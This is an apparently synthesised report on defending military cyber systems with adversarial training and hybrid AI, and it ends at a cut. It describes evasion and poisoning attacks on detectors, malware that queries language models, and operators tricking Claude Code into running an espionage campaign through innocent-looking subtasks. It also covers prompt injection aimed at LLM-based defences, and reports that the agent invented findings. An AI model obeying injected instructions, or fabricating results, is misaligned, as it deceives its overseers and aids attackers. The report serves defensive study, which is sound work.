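# Adversarial Training and Hybrid AI Systems as Defences for Military Cyber Systems

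## Military cyber defences and the threats that AI produces

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers attack their own model with altered inputs, then train it on those inputs, correctly labelled, alongside ordinary ones. A hybrid system combines the model with a different kind of component, such as a set of written rules or a program that limits what the model may do, so that an attacker who fools the model must still get past the other component. Both methods matter to armed forces because military networks increasingly rely on learned models to detect malicious software, intruders and fraudulent email, and an attacker who can make such a model err can go undetected. However, most of the published evidence comes from civilian research systems, and it is far from clear how much of it applies to military networks.

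A conventional antivirus program compares each file with signatures, which are patterns that analysts have written down from known threats. A learned detector is instead trained on many files labelled "harmful" or "harmless". The training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs mostly match the labels. The model can then detect a harmful program that has no signature. However, no one has written down the rule it applies, and that rule may depend on features that an attacker can easily change.

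### What the learned defences take in and put out

A malware detector takes in a file, usually a program, and scores how likely it is to be harmful. In many detectors, other software first converts the file into a list of numbers describing its size, the system functions it calls and the text inside it, and the model receives only those numbers. Some detectors instead run the program in a sealed environment and score its behaviour.

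A network intrusion detector analyses records of which machine contacted which, when, for how long, and how much data went each way. It labels or scores each connection, or a stretch of activity on one machine. Encryption hides the content of much traffic, so the detector often has to rely on these records alone. A mail filter analyses a message's text, sender, links and attachments, then delivers, holds or rejects the message.

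The newest kind of defence is the agent, a language model with access to tools. It receives alerts, logs, suspicious files and a task in plain words, and produces a written verdict or takes an action, such as disconnecting a laptop from the network. The US Army has such agents, as well as a monitoring platform called Panoptic Junction. Agents are hard to defend because they read logs and files as language, and may treat text written by an attacker as an instruction.

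### How a model errs, and how researchers count the errors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model misclassify it, without changing the input's real function or meaning. The most familiar examples are images. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts*, an article in The Defence Horizon Journal, describes a US Army Research Laboratory demonstration that stickers on a vehicle can keep an image-recognition system from identifying it as a military target. The stickers do not affect how the vehicle drives. Preserving function is much harder in cyber defence, because a program may not start if even a few of its bytes are changed, whereas an image can tolerate small changes to its pixels.

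An evasion attack alters an input to mislead a trained model that is already in use. Suppose a program copies documents off a laptop, and a detector scores it 0.9 out of 1 for harmfulness. The program's author pads it with text from ordinary office software, and the score drops to 0.3, although the program still copies documents.

A poisoning attack corrupts the data from which a model learns. Suppose a headquarters retrains its mail filter every week on the messages that staff mark as safe. An intruder who controls a few staff accounts sends them phishing mail, which tricks people into giving up a password or opening a harmful file, and marks it as safe. The next week's filter lets it in. *Understanding Adversarial AI* (2025), Shaza Arif's article for The Forge, a site of Australia's Department of Defence, also describes the extraction attack, in which someone queries a model repeatedly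 to draw out sensitive information. The article's military examples are scenarios that Arif does not tie to recorded incidents. In one, poisoning has made a sonar classifier worse at telling friendly ships from hostile ones.

A hypothetical test of 1,000 files, 900 harmless and 100 harmful, shows how the usual measures relate to each other. The detector flags 95 of the harmful files and 9 of the harmless ones.

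- The true positive rate, the share of threats that the detector catches, is 95%.
- The false positive rate, the share of harmless files that set off an alarm, is 1%.
- Clean accuracy, the share of right answers on inputs that nobody has attacked, is 98.6% (95 plus 891, out of 1,000).

Suppose an attacker alters the 95 harmful files that the detector caught, and 57 of them now get through, an attack success rate of 60%. Clean accuracy is still 98.6%, because it counts only unaltered files. A commander can therefore infer very little from high clean accuracy about how a detector will perform against an opponent who tries to evade it. Clean accuracy can also overstate a detector's usefulness when there is no such opponent. A detector that passed every file would catch nothing harmful but still score 90% on this test.

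Lowering a detector's alarm threshold makes it catch more threats but also flag more harmless files, so researchers usually fix the false positive rate and report the true positive rate at that setting. Even a small false positive rate can overwhelm the people who answer the alarms. If a network carries ten million connections a day and 100 of them are hostile, a detector with a 99% true positive rate and a 0.1% false positive rate will flag 99 hostile connections and about 10,000 harmless ones, so roughly one alarm in a hundred is real.

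### Three things that people call an AI-generated threat

The threats that AI produces include content that AI writes, attacks that AI agents run, and inputs that someone has optimised against the defender's own model. AI-written content includes phishing messages and program code. In an agent-run attack, the AI itself scans machines, tries passwords and decides what to do next. Optimised inputs are the adversarial examples described above, and they needn't involve a language model. A simple program can produce them by trying one change after another and keeping those that lower the detector's score.

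In the clearest wartime case of an attack using AI-generated content, a language model wrote the commands for a malicious program. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025) describes emails that CERT-UA, Ukraine's national computer emergency response team, found circulating among government bodies in July 2025, in an attack on the security and defence sector. The attackers posed as a ministry representative and sent the emails from a real account that they had taken over. The attachment contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG, which collected details of the computer, searched three common folders for documents, and sent them out. The program contained written descriptions of the commands it needed for this work, and a language model turned them into actual commands as it ran.

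Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) covers the same malware under the name PROMPTSTEAL. *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in MITRE ATT&CK's public catalogue of attack techniques, confirms that both names refer to the same malware. Google's analysts found that the program posed as an image generator, queried the model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct through the hosting platform Hugging Face, probably with stolen access tokens, and ran the output without checking it. This was the first time they had seen malware query a language model in live operations. They attribute its use to the Russian group APT28 without reservation, while CERT-UA makes the same link with moderate confidence.

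The language model may not have added much, since the commands were short Windows instructions that a competent malware author could have written. Any benefit probably came from making the malware harder for a file scanner to detect, because the file did not contain the incriminating commands. However, written requests for commands to copy documents are suspicious in a supposed image generator, and the malware had to contact an outside service before it could steal anything.

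In other samples, malware authors used AI specifically to get past detectors. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes PROMPTFLUX, a program built to request new versions of its own code from Google's Gemini model, every hour in one variant. The analysts judged it still under development and unable to compromise a network, and its author had disabled the self-rewriting function in the sample they studied. The group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes two malware families used in operations against Ukrainian organisations, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, whose authors had a language model write large amounts of idle code to hide the harmful part. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times. This closely resembles an evasion attack, but Google's analysts don't report that anyone tuned the padding against a particular detector, and without that feedback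 the attackers would be guessing at what evades detection.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented attack run by AI agents. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, detected the attack in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to standard security-testing tools. They told the agent that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

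Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting to breaking in. In one sequence Anthropic describes, the agent spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and breaking in. Human review took two to ten minutes. At its peak, the operation sent several requests a second, far more than a person could type.

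There are reasons to discount this evidence somewhat. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic is also describing its own product, and its account names no victims and includes no technical traces that outsiders could use to test the attribution. Still, later evidence supports the same conclusion. In the November 2026 edition of its report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a system called exploit_agent, which its analysts had found on an exposed server. According to NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'*, the system compares a program's code before and after a security update, works out which flaw the update fixed, then writes and launches an exploit, all without human approval. The server also held stolen data, but Google did not establish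 that the system's own exploits had obtained it, and the targets seem to have been French media and education websites rather than military systems.

First-hand reporting is most limited on inputs aimed at the defender's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group lists one example seen in operations, a publicly available remote-control program called FRUITSHELL. It contains text meant to get it past security systems built on language models. This technique, called prompt injection, hides instructions in data that a language model reads so that the model follows them as if its user had given them. The group doesn't report whether the injection worked on anyone.

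### Why a defence against one threat may not help against another

The attackers in the espionage campaign relied on common tools and stolen passwords, and wrote little malware of their own. A malware detector hardened by adversarial training on thousands of disguised programs would therefore have had few such programs to examine. The attack left traces in network traffic and logins, so defence depended on intrusion detection and on how fast the defenders could respond.

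TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* quotes Google's November 2026 finding that agent frameworks "currently trade stealth for velocity". An ordinary intrusion detector has a fair chance of noticing a noisy agent, but the agent could do serious damage in the minutes between the alarm and the response. In one campaign that TechRadar describes, an attacker who had probably used AI tools went from a first foothold to control of the victim's whole Windows domain within minutes. Google also expects agents to become stealthier.

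Recognising that AI wrote something also doesn't help much. An optimised adversarial example may be an old, human-written program with a few added bytes, which a test for machine-written code would miss. The same test applied to email would flag many legitimate messages, now that staff officers also draft with language models.

Anthropic responded by banning the accounts and improving its misuse detection. That works while the attacker depends on a model hosted by a company that watches for misuse. However, LAMEHUG used a freely available model on a public platform, and exploit_agent ran partly on models that its operator hosted himself. An agent could also combine these categories of threat by writing a phishing message, testing its attachment against a copy of the defender's filter, and altering the attachment until it passes.

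### What "hybrid" means

The term "hybrid" has at least three uses in this field, and they imply quite different capabilities. The oldest stems from a split within AI research. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* recounts that logic and explicit reasoning dominated AI research in its first decades, and that methods that learn from data gained ground from the 1980s. A neurosymbolic system combines the two. For example, a neural network might judge that a connection looks normal, while a written rule forbids a printer from opening an administrator's session on a file server. Malware that opens such a session from the printer breaks the rule even if it fools the neural network.

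Engineers also call a defence hybrid when it combines a learned detector with conventional tools, such as signatures, a firewall, or a fixed program that checks each action an agent proposes before it takes effect. This kind of hybrid need not use logical reasoning. Engineers combine the parts in the hope that they will fail on different inputs.

In research papers, "hybrid" can instead mean a generative model combined with reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and reward. The generative model proposes altered malware or attack traffic, and the reward steers it towards versions that evade a detector. Researchers build such systems mainly to produce attacks for training and testing. Both parts are learned, and the detector that goes into service may contain no rules. A buyer offered a "hybrid" product should ask which meaning the seller intends, because only the neurosymbolic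 design and the pairing with conventional tools add a defence that is not a learned model.

### What is different on a military network

The likely attacker is a state with time and money. In the campaign that Anthropic described, the group appears to have handed its persistent access to other teams once the first break-in had served its purpose. An opponent like that can probe a detector for months, or spread an intrusion across so many connections that none stands out. Tests that limit the attacker to a few hundred tries, or a few hours, will understate what such an opponent can do.

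Labelled data is scarce in military cyber defence. A commercial antivirus company collects samples from all its customers, whereas the defenders of a military network may have only a few confirmed intrusions to train on, and secrecy limits what they can share with allies. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* lists unfamiliar settings with little or poor data among the conditions that make mistaken military decisions by AI more likely. A small training set is also easier to poison, because each false example has more effect on the model.

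An enemy can capture a military detector more easily than a bank's, because the bank's sits in a guarded data centre while the military one may run on a laptop at a forward post or inside a vehicle. Whoever takes the device can test as many altered files on it as they like without being observed. If the device holds the model itself, they can also read its internals and mount a white-box attack, which uses full knowledge of the model. An attack without that access is a black-box attack. Losing one vehicle could then expose every unit that runs the same model. The problem is milder for commercial antivirus makers. Anyone can buy their product, but they can send out a new model quickly, while a military unit with a poor radio link may keep the old one for a long time.

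Missed intrusions and false alarms can both do serious harm. A missed intrusion can reveal plans or positions. The same article lists false-positive safety alerts at infrastructure sites among the things that could provoke a forceful response, and Arif warns that decisions based on corrupted data could lead to unintended escalation. Arif's main remedy is to keep a person in the loop, but Arif concedes that this loses some of the speed for which militaries wanted AI. Automatic response keeps that speed but gives attackers another way to disable a system. If a defence disconnects any machine that looks compromised, an attacker can take a healthy air-defence computer offline by making it look compromised, without breaking into it.

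## Deciding which attacks to defend against

Before developers can train a model on attacked inputs, they have to decide which attacks to prepare for. They record the decision in a threat model, a written statement of what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and which changes the attacker can make to an input. Without a threat model, a claim that a scanner stops 90% of attacks is hard to interpret, because the attacks could be those of an amateur or of an intelligence service that owns a copy of the scanner.

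### Goal, knowledge and permitted changes

The attacker's goal needs stating because experiments often count an attack as successful when it would not help an intruder. For example, a network detector may sort connections into classes such as harmless, flooding and scanning. If it labels an altered flooding attack "scanning", it has made an error but still raises an alarm. To avoid detection, an intruder needs the label "harmless". Someone who wants an automatic response to disrupt its owner's systems needs the detector to label a healthy machine "hostile", and training it to catch disguised intrusions won't necessarily prevent that.

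*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) divides an attacker's knowledge into four parts: the training data, the list of features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. The paper assumes a white-box attacker, who has all four. It justifies this with Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes two options for a black-box attacker. A query attack sends inputs to the live system and adapts to its responses. A transfer attack builds adversarial examples against a different model that the attacker has, then reuses them on the target.

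The term "black-box" does not specify how many times an attacker can query the detector or what each query returns, so a usable threat model must state both. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025) complain in *Vulnerability Disclosure through Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on NIDS* that many black-box experiments allow unlimited queries. Returning a numerical score helps the attacker far more than returning "blocked" or "delivered", because the score shows whether each small change made a difference.

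The permitted changes to an input x define its perturbation set P(x), which contains every altered version of x that the attacker can produce. A detector f is robust at x if f(x′) = y for every x′ in P(x), where y is the correct label. Otherwise, an attack on x can succeed. Adversarial training draws its attacked inputs from P(x), so mistakes in P(x) affect the trained model. If the set omits a change that attackers really make, the model is not trained to resist it. If the set includes changes that nobody can make, the model may lose accuracy on ordinary inputs to resist attacks that will never occur.

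### Why a limit on the size of a change fits badly

Research on images usually defines P(x) by size:

P(x) = { x + δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. A small ε makes sense for a picture because the altered version should still look the same to a person.

People don't judge malware by looking at it. Nasr and colleagues point out that a sample that is still malicious after an attacker has modified 1,000 of its bytes is still valid malware, and that changing 100 bytes isn't inherently more obvious than changing 10. An attacker can also put any amount of text into a comment in a web page's code without altering how the page looks. Nasr and colleagues still count changed bytes as a rough measure of how hard an attack is and as a way to compare defences, which seems reasonable. The count becomes a problem when developers use it as the boundary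 of P(x), because an attacker has no reason to stay inside it.

Studies of network intrusion detectors still commonly limit the size of the changes an attacker can make. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at the US Military Academy, attacked three models in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. The models were trained on over a million records of traffic from internet-connected devices. The researchers rescaled the features to standard deviations and let the attack shift them by ε = 0.01 to 0.1. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, scored 99.98% on unaltered records but lost 73 percentage points at ε = 0.01. A convolutional neural network kept 95.5% accuracy at the same setting.

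This is good evidence that the forest's classifications can depend on tiny numerical differences, but weaker evidence that an intruder could exploit the flaw. A change of a hundredth of a standard deviation has no obvious meaning for some features, such as whether a connection uses TCP, the internet's main protocol for reliable delivery. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that changes to the features may not match anything an attacker could do to real packets.

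A size limit can therefore admit impossible inputs while excluding ones an attacker could easily produce. For researchers who must use one, *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) recommends counting how many features change (the ℓ0 norm) instead of measuring how far they move. Distances on different features aren't comparable, since no common scale relates 200 extra bytes to a different port number. It is more useful to ask what an attacker can control than how large a change is.

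### From the model's numbers back to a working file

Researchers use the term "feature space" for all the lists of numbers a model can receive, and "problem space" for the real programs, messages and traffic that those numbers represent. An experimenter can easily attack a model in the feature space by changing the numbers directly, but a real attacker has to change the program, message or traffic and accept whatever numbers result.

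Pierazzi and colleagues call the difficulty of getting from the desired numbers to a real object the inverse feature-mapping problem. Let φ(x) be the numbers that the software extracts from file x. Many different files can give the same φ(x), and some lists of numbers match no file at all, so nobody can run φ backwards. An attacker may calculate that adding δ to the numbers would fool the model, and then find that every edit T that produces δ changes something else too:

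φ(T(x)) = φ(x) + δ + η

The extra term η stands for side-effect features. For example, if the attacker adds a call to a harmless system function, the program also needs valid parameters and the libraries the call depends on, and these also change the feature values. These changes may help or hurt the attack, and the attacker usually has to build the file and test it to find out which.

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an altered object must meet to belong in P(x). The document-copying program from the previous section, padded with office text, illustrates each one.

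- **Available transformations.** The attacker must have a way to make the change automatically. Adding text to a program is usually possible, while removing the function that copies the documents would defeat the purpose.
- **Preserved behaviour.** No general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, so the condition relies on tests. The original and the padded version must give the same results on an agreed set of them, such as copying the same documents.
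- **Plausibility.** The result must look genuine to a person who inspects it. The repetitive idle code in LONGSTREAM would struggle here.
- **Survival of preprocessing.** The change must outlast any clean-up before the model runs. If the scanner discards unused text, the padding disappears and the score goes back up.

Earlier attacks often failed the last condition. One well-known method disguised Android malware by adding entries to the list of permissions that an app requests, and a simple check for unused permissions would undo it. Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attack could do better. They copied working pieces of code from harmless Android apps into malicious ones, only adding code so as not to break the malware. Using a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded DREBIN, a leading detector of the time, and a version of it that other researchers had hardened. Each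 app took minutes on average to produce. The experiment is old and concerns phones, but it shows that an attack can meet all four conditions and still be practical.

They also proved that an attack on the real file can exist only if an attack on its numbers exists, provided that the limits on the numbers are no tighter than what real files allow. This helps with testing because a proof that no permitted change to the numbers fools the model would also cover every real file. Finding a change to the numbers that does fool the model doesn't prove that a real attack exists, because there may be no file to match it.

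### Traffic that could not exist

The features of a network record depend on one another, so changing one without the others can produce a record of traffic that no one could send. For example, a connection might have 10 packets and 5,000 bytes, with a mean packet size of 500 bytes. If the detector is less likely to flag larger transfers, an attack in feature space might raise the byte count to 6,000 and leave the other two numbers unchanged. The altered record evades the detector, but 10 packets totalling 6,000 bytes would have a mean size of 600 bytes, not 500.

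An attacker who really wants to send 6,000 bytes can enlarge the packets, which raises the mean to 600, or send 12 packets of 500 bytes. If the connection lasts two seconds, either choice raises the data rate from 2,500 to 3,000 bytes a second, and the second option also raises the packet rate from five a second to six. These are side-effect features, and any of them could make the detector suspicious again. Other features, such as the time that a reply takes to arrive, are largely out of the attacker's hands. (Traffic records that a diffusion model generates need the same check.)

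A detector that rejected every record whose three numbers don't agree would stop very few intruders. The monitoring software calculates all three from packets that really crossed the network, so they agree whatever the sender does. The check is mainly useful for removing false successes from experiments.

Sheatsley and colleagues, including a researcher from the US Army's research laboratory, measured how common these false successes are. They began with a long list of candidate rules about which feature values can occur together, and deleted every rule that a genuine record broke. The remaining rules included facts about networks, such as that a refused connection carries no data. They then attacked their models with projected gradient descent, a standard method that takes many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error. Up to 82% of the resulting adversarial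 examples broke the rules.

The researchers then used a logic solver to repair the impossible examples by adjusting a few features. The model classified many of the repaired examples correctly, and on a set of phishing websites its accuracy under attack rose by up to 34%. Part of that gain arose because the solver could not repair about 40% of the phishing examples, and the researchers counted each of those as a correct answer. That scoring is defensible, since no attacker could use an impossible input, but it does not mean the model became better at recognising attacks.

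*Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Its attack had network rules built in from the start, so it made only changes that obeyed them. The attack still caused misclassification more than 95% of the time, about as often as attacks on images. When the attacker could control only five randomly chosen features, roughly half the attempts still worked.

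The two results are compatible. Attacks designed for images mostly produce impossible records when applied to network data, whereas an attack designed around the rules of network protocols loses little effectiveness. The 2021 experiments support this reading. After ten steps, projected gradient descent broke the rules in nearly 60% of cases, while a second attack that changed one influential feature at a time broke them in at most 10%. A defender should discard the impossible examples but not assume that the rules provide much protection.

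Neither experiment closely resembles a military network, however. Both used NSL-KDD, a set of intrusion records derived from data published in 1999, and in 2021 the researchers' own model scored only about 70% on it before any attack. Both experiments altered records rather than live traffic, and Ennaji and colleagues criticise the 2020 work for leaving unclear how it enforced the rules and validated the examples. In 2021, rules learned from the training records alone also wrongly rejected 1.7% of the unaltered network records in the test set. At that rate, a filter based on those rules would flag 170,000 connections a day on a network with ten million daily connections.

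### Do real attackers optimise their inputs?

Everything so far assumes an attacker who searches for the best alteration, but many security researchers doubt that such attackers exist outside laboratories. Such an attacker can use a gradient, which shows how much the model's error would change with each input number, and so which change to make next. According to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), abundant evidence suggests that actual attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics instead. The paper's material includes 100 evasive phishing pages and the entries to a 2021 anti-phishing contest.

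The argument is strongest for network intrusion detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) notes that an outsider can neither see inside the model nor query it, and cannot adjust features freely because they constrain one another. It considers blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) adds that a detector is even harder to attack if it keeps changing. Ennaji and colleagues, who design black-box attacks themselves, rate the feasibility of query-based methods as low, partly because defenders easily notice the queries.

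*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) also reviews published examples of supposedly real attacks, most of them from MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and argues that some would not achieve what a real attacker wants. It notes that in others, academics attacked a working product without malice, and it isn't clear who else would bother. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a study by the American research organisation RAND, came to a similar view of military AI. It found that many attacks meant to hide objects from the US Department of Defense's systems were infeasible in the field, and judged that older methods of hiding things were often cheaper and more effective.

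Disguising malware by hand takes effort for every sample, whereas *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, notes that an optimiser produces adversarial examples automatically and at scale, provided that the attacker can turn the changes into real files. Nasr and colleagues accept that optimisation is rarely the easiest method, but found that it was against Gmail's file-type router, because Google had published the model. They also argue that writing malware and fooling models are different skills, so one person can write the program and another can disguise it without knowing how it works.

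A state that has captured a detector has much the same access to it as someone working with a published model, and it can afford to hire both specialists. The sceptics' points about access therefore don't apply to it, but their point about easier alternatives still might, since a stolen password can make attacking the detector unnecessary.

The lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a successful evasion sets off no alarm, and an investigator who later finds a padded file can't easily tell whether its author chose the padding by gradient, by trial and error, or by luck. Still, the sceptics are probably right about the typical intruder. P(x) should therefore include simple, blind alterations as well as optimised ones. A scanner that resists a sophisticated optimiser but fails when someone repacks a file with a common tool is not protected against the attacks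 it is most likely to face.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

The consequences of an attack on military AI also depend on whether anyone recognises it as an attack. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), a RAND Europe study for the UK Foreign Office, uses five scenarios to illustrate the range of ways that attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could unsettle relations between states. Scenarios can't show how often such attacks happen, so the study doesn't contradict RAND's 2022 scepticism about how feasible one kind of attack was.

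RAND's most relevant finding for cyber defence from the scenarios is that governments will struggle to distinguish a deliberate attack from an ordinary failure of a fragile model. Even when they suspect an attack, attribution is hard, and it becomes harder as non-state groups acquire the same techniques. Both problems make miscalculation more likely. RAND also warns that conventional and nuclear forces share some command, control and communications systems, so an attack aimed at conventional forces could accidentally reach nuclear systems.

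It is difficult to tell from a missed intrusion whether the attacker deliberately evaded the model. The log records a low score for a hostile connection, but the score could also be low because the training data contained no traffic of that kind. A model whose answers flip after tiny changes may also make mistakes because of ordinary noise. An investigator can learn a little more from a file by removing the parts that do nothing and scoring it again. If the score jumps from 0.3 to 0.9, those parts hid the malware. This still doesn't prove intent, because plenty of legitimate software contains unused material and the author may have padded the file for some other reason.

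RAND recommends reviews after significant incidents, better information sharing with allies, fallback options for when a system fails, and channels for talking to adversaries during a crisis. A written threat model would help with the reviews, because investigators could check whether the defenders had expected an attacker to produce the input that the system missed.

### A threat model for a military mail gateway

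Suppose a headquarters runs a learned malware scanner on its mail gateway, the server that receives all outside email. The same model runs on laptops at forward posts. The entries below are hypothetical, but each is specific enough to test or dispute.

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Have the gateway deliver a harmful attachment as harmless |
| Knowledge | Full: the model, its feature software and its alarm threshold, from a captured laptop. The attacker also knows what other defences surround the model |
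| Queries | Unlimited on the captured copy. On the live gateway, 10,000 messages over six months from many senders, with only "delivered" or "blocked" in return |
| Starting files | Working malicious programs and documents that the scanner currently catches |
| Available transformations | Adding unused content or working code from harmless files, repacking, renaming, and rewriting code without changing its function. No limit on changed bytes below the gateway's 25-megabyte maximum |
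| Preserved behaviour | In a sealed test environment, the altered file takes the same documents and contacts the same servers as the original |
| Plausibility | The file opens without an error, and its name and type suit the covering message, so that a staff officer would open it |
| Preprocessing | The change still works after the gateway has unpacked archives and stripped hidden data from documents |
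| Out of scope | Poisoned retraining data, harmless mail altered so that the gateway blocks it, and phishing messages without attachments |

The defence is difficult mostly because the captured laptop holds the same model as the gateway. If the headquarters trained a separate model for the gateway and kept it off the laptops, the attacker would have to rely on transfer attacks and the 10,000 live messages, and the knowledge entry would change from white-box to black-box. That may be easier than making the shared model robust.

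To sample P(x), testers alter the starting files, run each result alongside its original, and discard any that no longer work. They then pass the rest through the gateway's unpacking before the model scores them. They can try only a small part of the set, so the attack success rate they measure is a minimum, and an opponent with more time may do better. The out-of-scope entries also need owners. For example, a phishing message that only asks for a password carries no attachment, so a model with a perfect score on this test would not stop it.

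## Training a malware detector on attacks against it

After choosing a perturbation set, developers can train a detector against it. Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to minimise the loss, which measures how wrong each answer is. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. Adversarial training also counts the loss on the most damaging version of each file that the attacker could produce. The experiments below all used public or commercial collections of Windows and Android programs, and none took place on a military network.

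### The objective and the loop

For a detector f with parameters θ and a loss function L, the developer wants to solve

min over θ of Σ [ λ · max L(f(x′, θ), y) + (1 − λ) · L(f(x, θ), y) ]

The sum covers every training file x with its correct label y, and the maximum covers every altered version x′ in P(x). The attacker picks x′ to raise the loss, and the developer picks θ to lower it. The weight λ ranges from 0, which gives ordinary training, to 1, which trains the model on altered files alone. *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (Lucas, Pai and colleagues, 2023) gives the objective in this form and notes that 0.5 is a common choice for λ.

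Nobody can solve this exactly for a realistic detector, so developers approximate it with a loop:

1. Take a small batch of labelled files from the training data.
2. Attack the current model, searching P(x) for altered files that raise its loss.
3. Add the altered files to the batch with their true labels. Disguised malware keeps the label "harmful".
4. Change θ slightly, in the direction that lowers the combined loss.
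5. Repeat with the next batch, attacking the updated model.

Because of the last step, this method does more than add old attacks to the training data. Each update makes the alterations that just worked less effective, so the next search has to find new ones.

A detector with two features can illustrate one pass through the loop. Suppose it computes the score 2a + b − 1, with weights (2, 1) and bias −1, and flags any program that scores above zero. A malicious program with features (1, 0.5) scores 1.5, so the detector catches it. Now suppose the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.5. A size limit fits malware badly, but it keeps the arithmetic short. Because both weights are positive, the best attack lowers both features by 0.5, to (0.5, 0), which reduces the score to 0, on the detector's boundary.

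The logistic loss for a malicious program with score s is ln(1 + e^(−s)). It is 0.20 for the original program and 0.69 for the altered one. With λ = 0.5, the training loss is 0.5 × 0.69 + 0.5 × 0.20, or about 0.45. Ordinary training would use only the 0.20 loss, so it would adjust the detector only slightly.

The update then lowers the loss. One large step (real training takes many small ones) changes the weights to about (2.22, 1.05) and the bias to −0.66. The altered program now scores 0.45, so the detector catches it. But a harmless program with features (0.4, 0.1), which scored −0.1 before the update, now scores 0.33 and triggers a false alarm. Real batches also contain harmless programs, whose losses push the scores back down, so the finished detector is a compromise between catching altered programs and avoiding false alarms. This compromise causes the drop in clean accuracy seen in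 most of the experiments.

### Finding the worst version of a program

The maximum was easy to find with two features and a linear score. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Robust Detection of Binary Encoded Malware* (Al-Dujaili, Huang and colleagues, 2018), an early application of this objective to malware, studied a detector whose input is a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether a Windows program has a certain feature. The researchers assumed that an attacker can safely add features but not remove any. A program that lacks k of the features then has 2^k possible versions, or about 10^30 when k is 100, which is too many to check individually. They therefore used gradients to find a few promising versions and trained on the one with the highest loss.

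Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, supports this shortcut. When the loss is smooth, the gradient at the worst x′ shows how to change θ to lower the worst-case loss, so the update can treat x′ like any other training file. But the theorem assumes that the search has found the true worst case. Training on a version that raises the loss without maximising it has worked well for images, but it isn't guaranteed to work.

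During training, Al-Dujaili and colleagues generated adversarial versions of only the malicious programs, because developers of harmless software have no reason to set off an alarm. This is sensible for an antivirus product, but it leaves out an enemy who wants to cause false alarms.

### Three attacks on raw bytes

The search is harder still when the detector reads a program's raw bytes, because the altered program must still run. Lucas and colleagues (2023) trained one such detector, a neural network called MalConv, on 278,316 Windows programs from VirusTotal, a service that runs uploaded files through many antivirus products. They labelled a program malicious if at least 40 products flagged it and harmless if none did. This leaves out the doubtful cases, which a real detector also has to judge.

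They used three white-box attacks, all designed to leave the program working as before:

- The replacement attack swaps instructions for equivalent ones, or reorders them where the order doesn't matter.
- The displacement attack moves blocks of code elsewhere in the file and fills the gaps with instructions that do nothing.
- The appending attack adds bytes to the end of the file.

In each case the attacker keeps the changes that most mislead the detector. Displacement and appending make the file bigger, and the researchers allowed it to grow by 1%, 3% or 5%. An attack succeeded if the program's score fell below the level at which the detector flags 0.1% of harmless programs.

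Training on the displacement attack cut its success rate from 90% to 5%. The rate fell from 26% to 6% for the replacement attack and from 84% to 30% for the appending attack. These are large improvements, but each is the best result from several training configurations, and all were measured on the same 100 malicious programs. With a sample that small, a measured rate of 5% would not be surprising if the true rate were 8%.

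Training a detector on one attack protected it only partly against others. Training on the strongest version of displacement reduced the success rate of replacement from 26% to 13% and that of appending from 84% to 55%. The researchers suggest that displacement and appending are similar because both insert a run of bytes chosen to mislead. Training on replacement, which inserts nothing, gave no protection against appending. When they trained one detector on all three attacks, displacement succeeded 14% of the time, replacement 13% and appending 21%. That detector also caught 49% of programs changed by a mixture of alterations it had never trained on, such as renaming or adding sections of the file, while the original detector caught 23%.

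The attacks used in training have to be aimed at the model. Training on random displacement lowered the displacement attack's success rate only from 90% to 78%, while training on the aimed version with the same settings lowered it to 13%. Random appending lowered the appending attack's success rate from 84% to 79%, and random replacement made no difference.

### What the training cost

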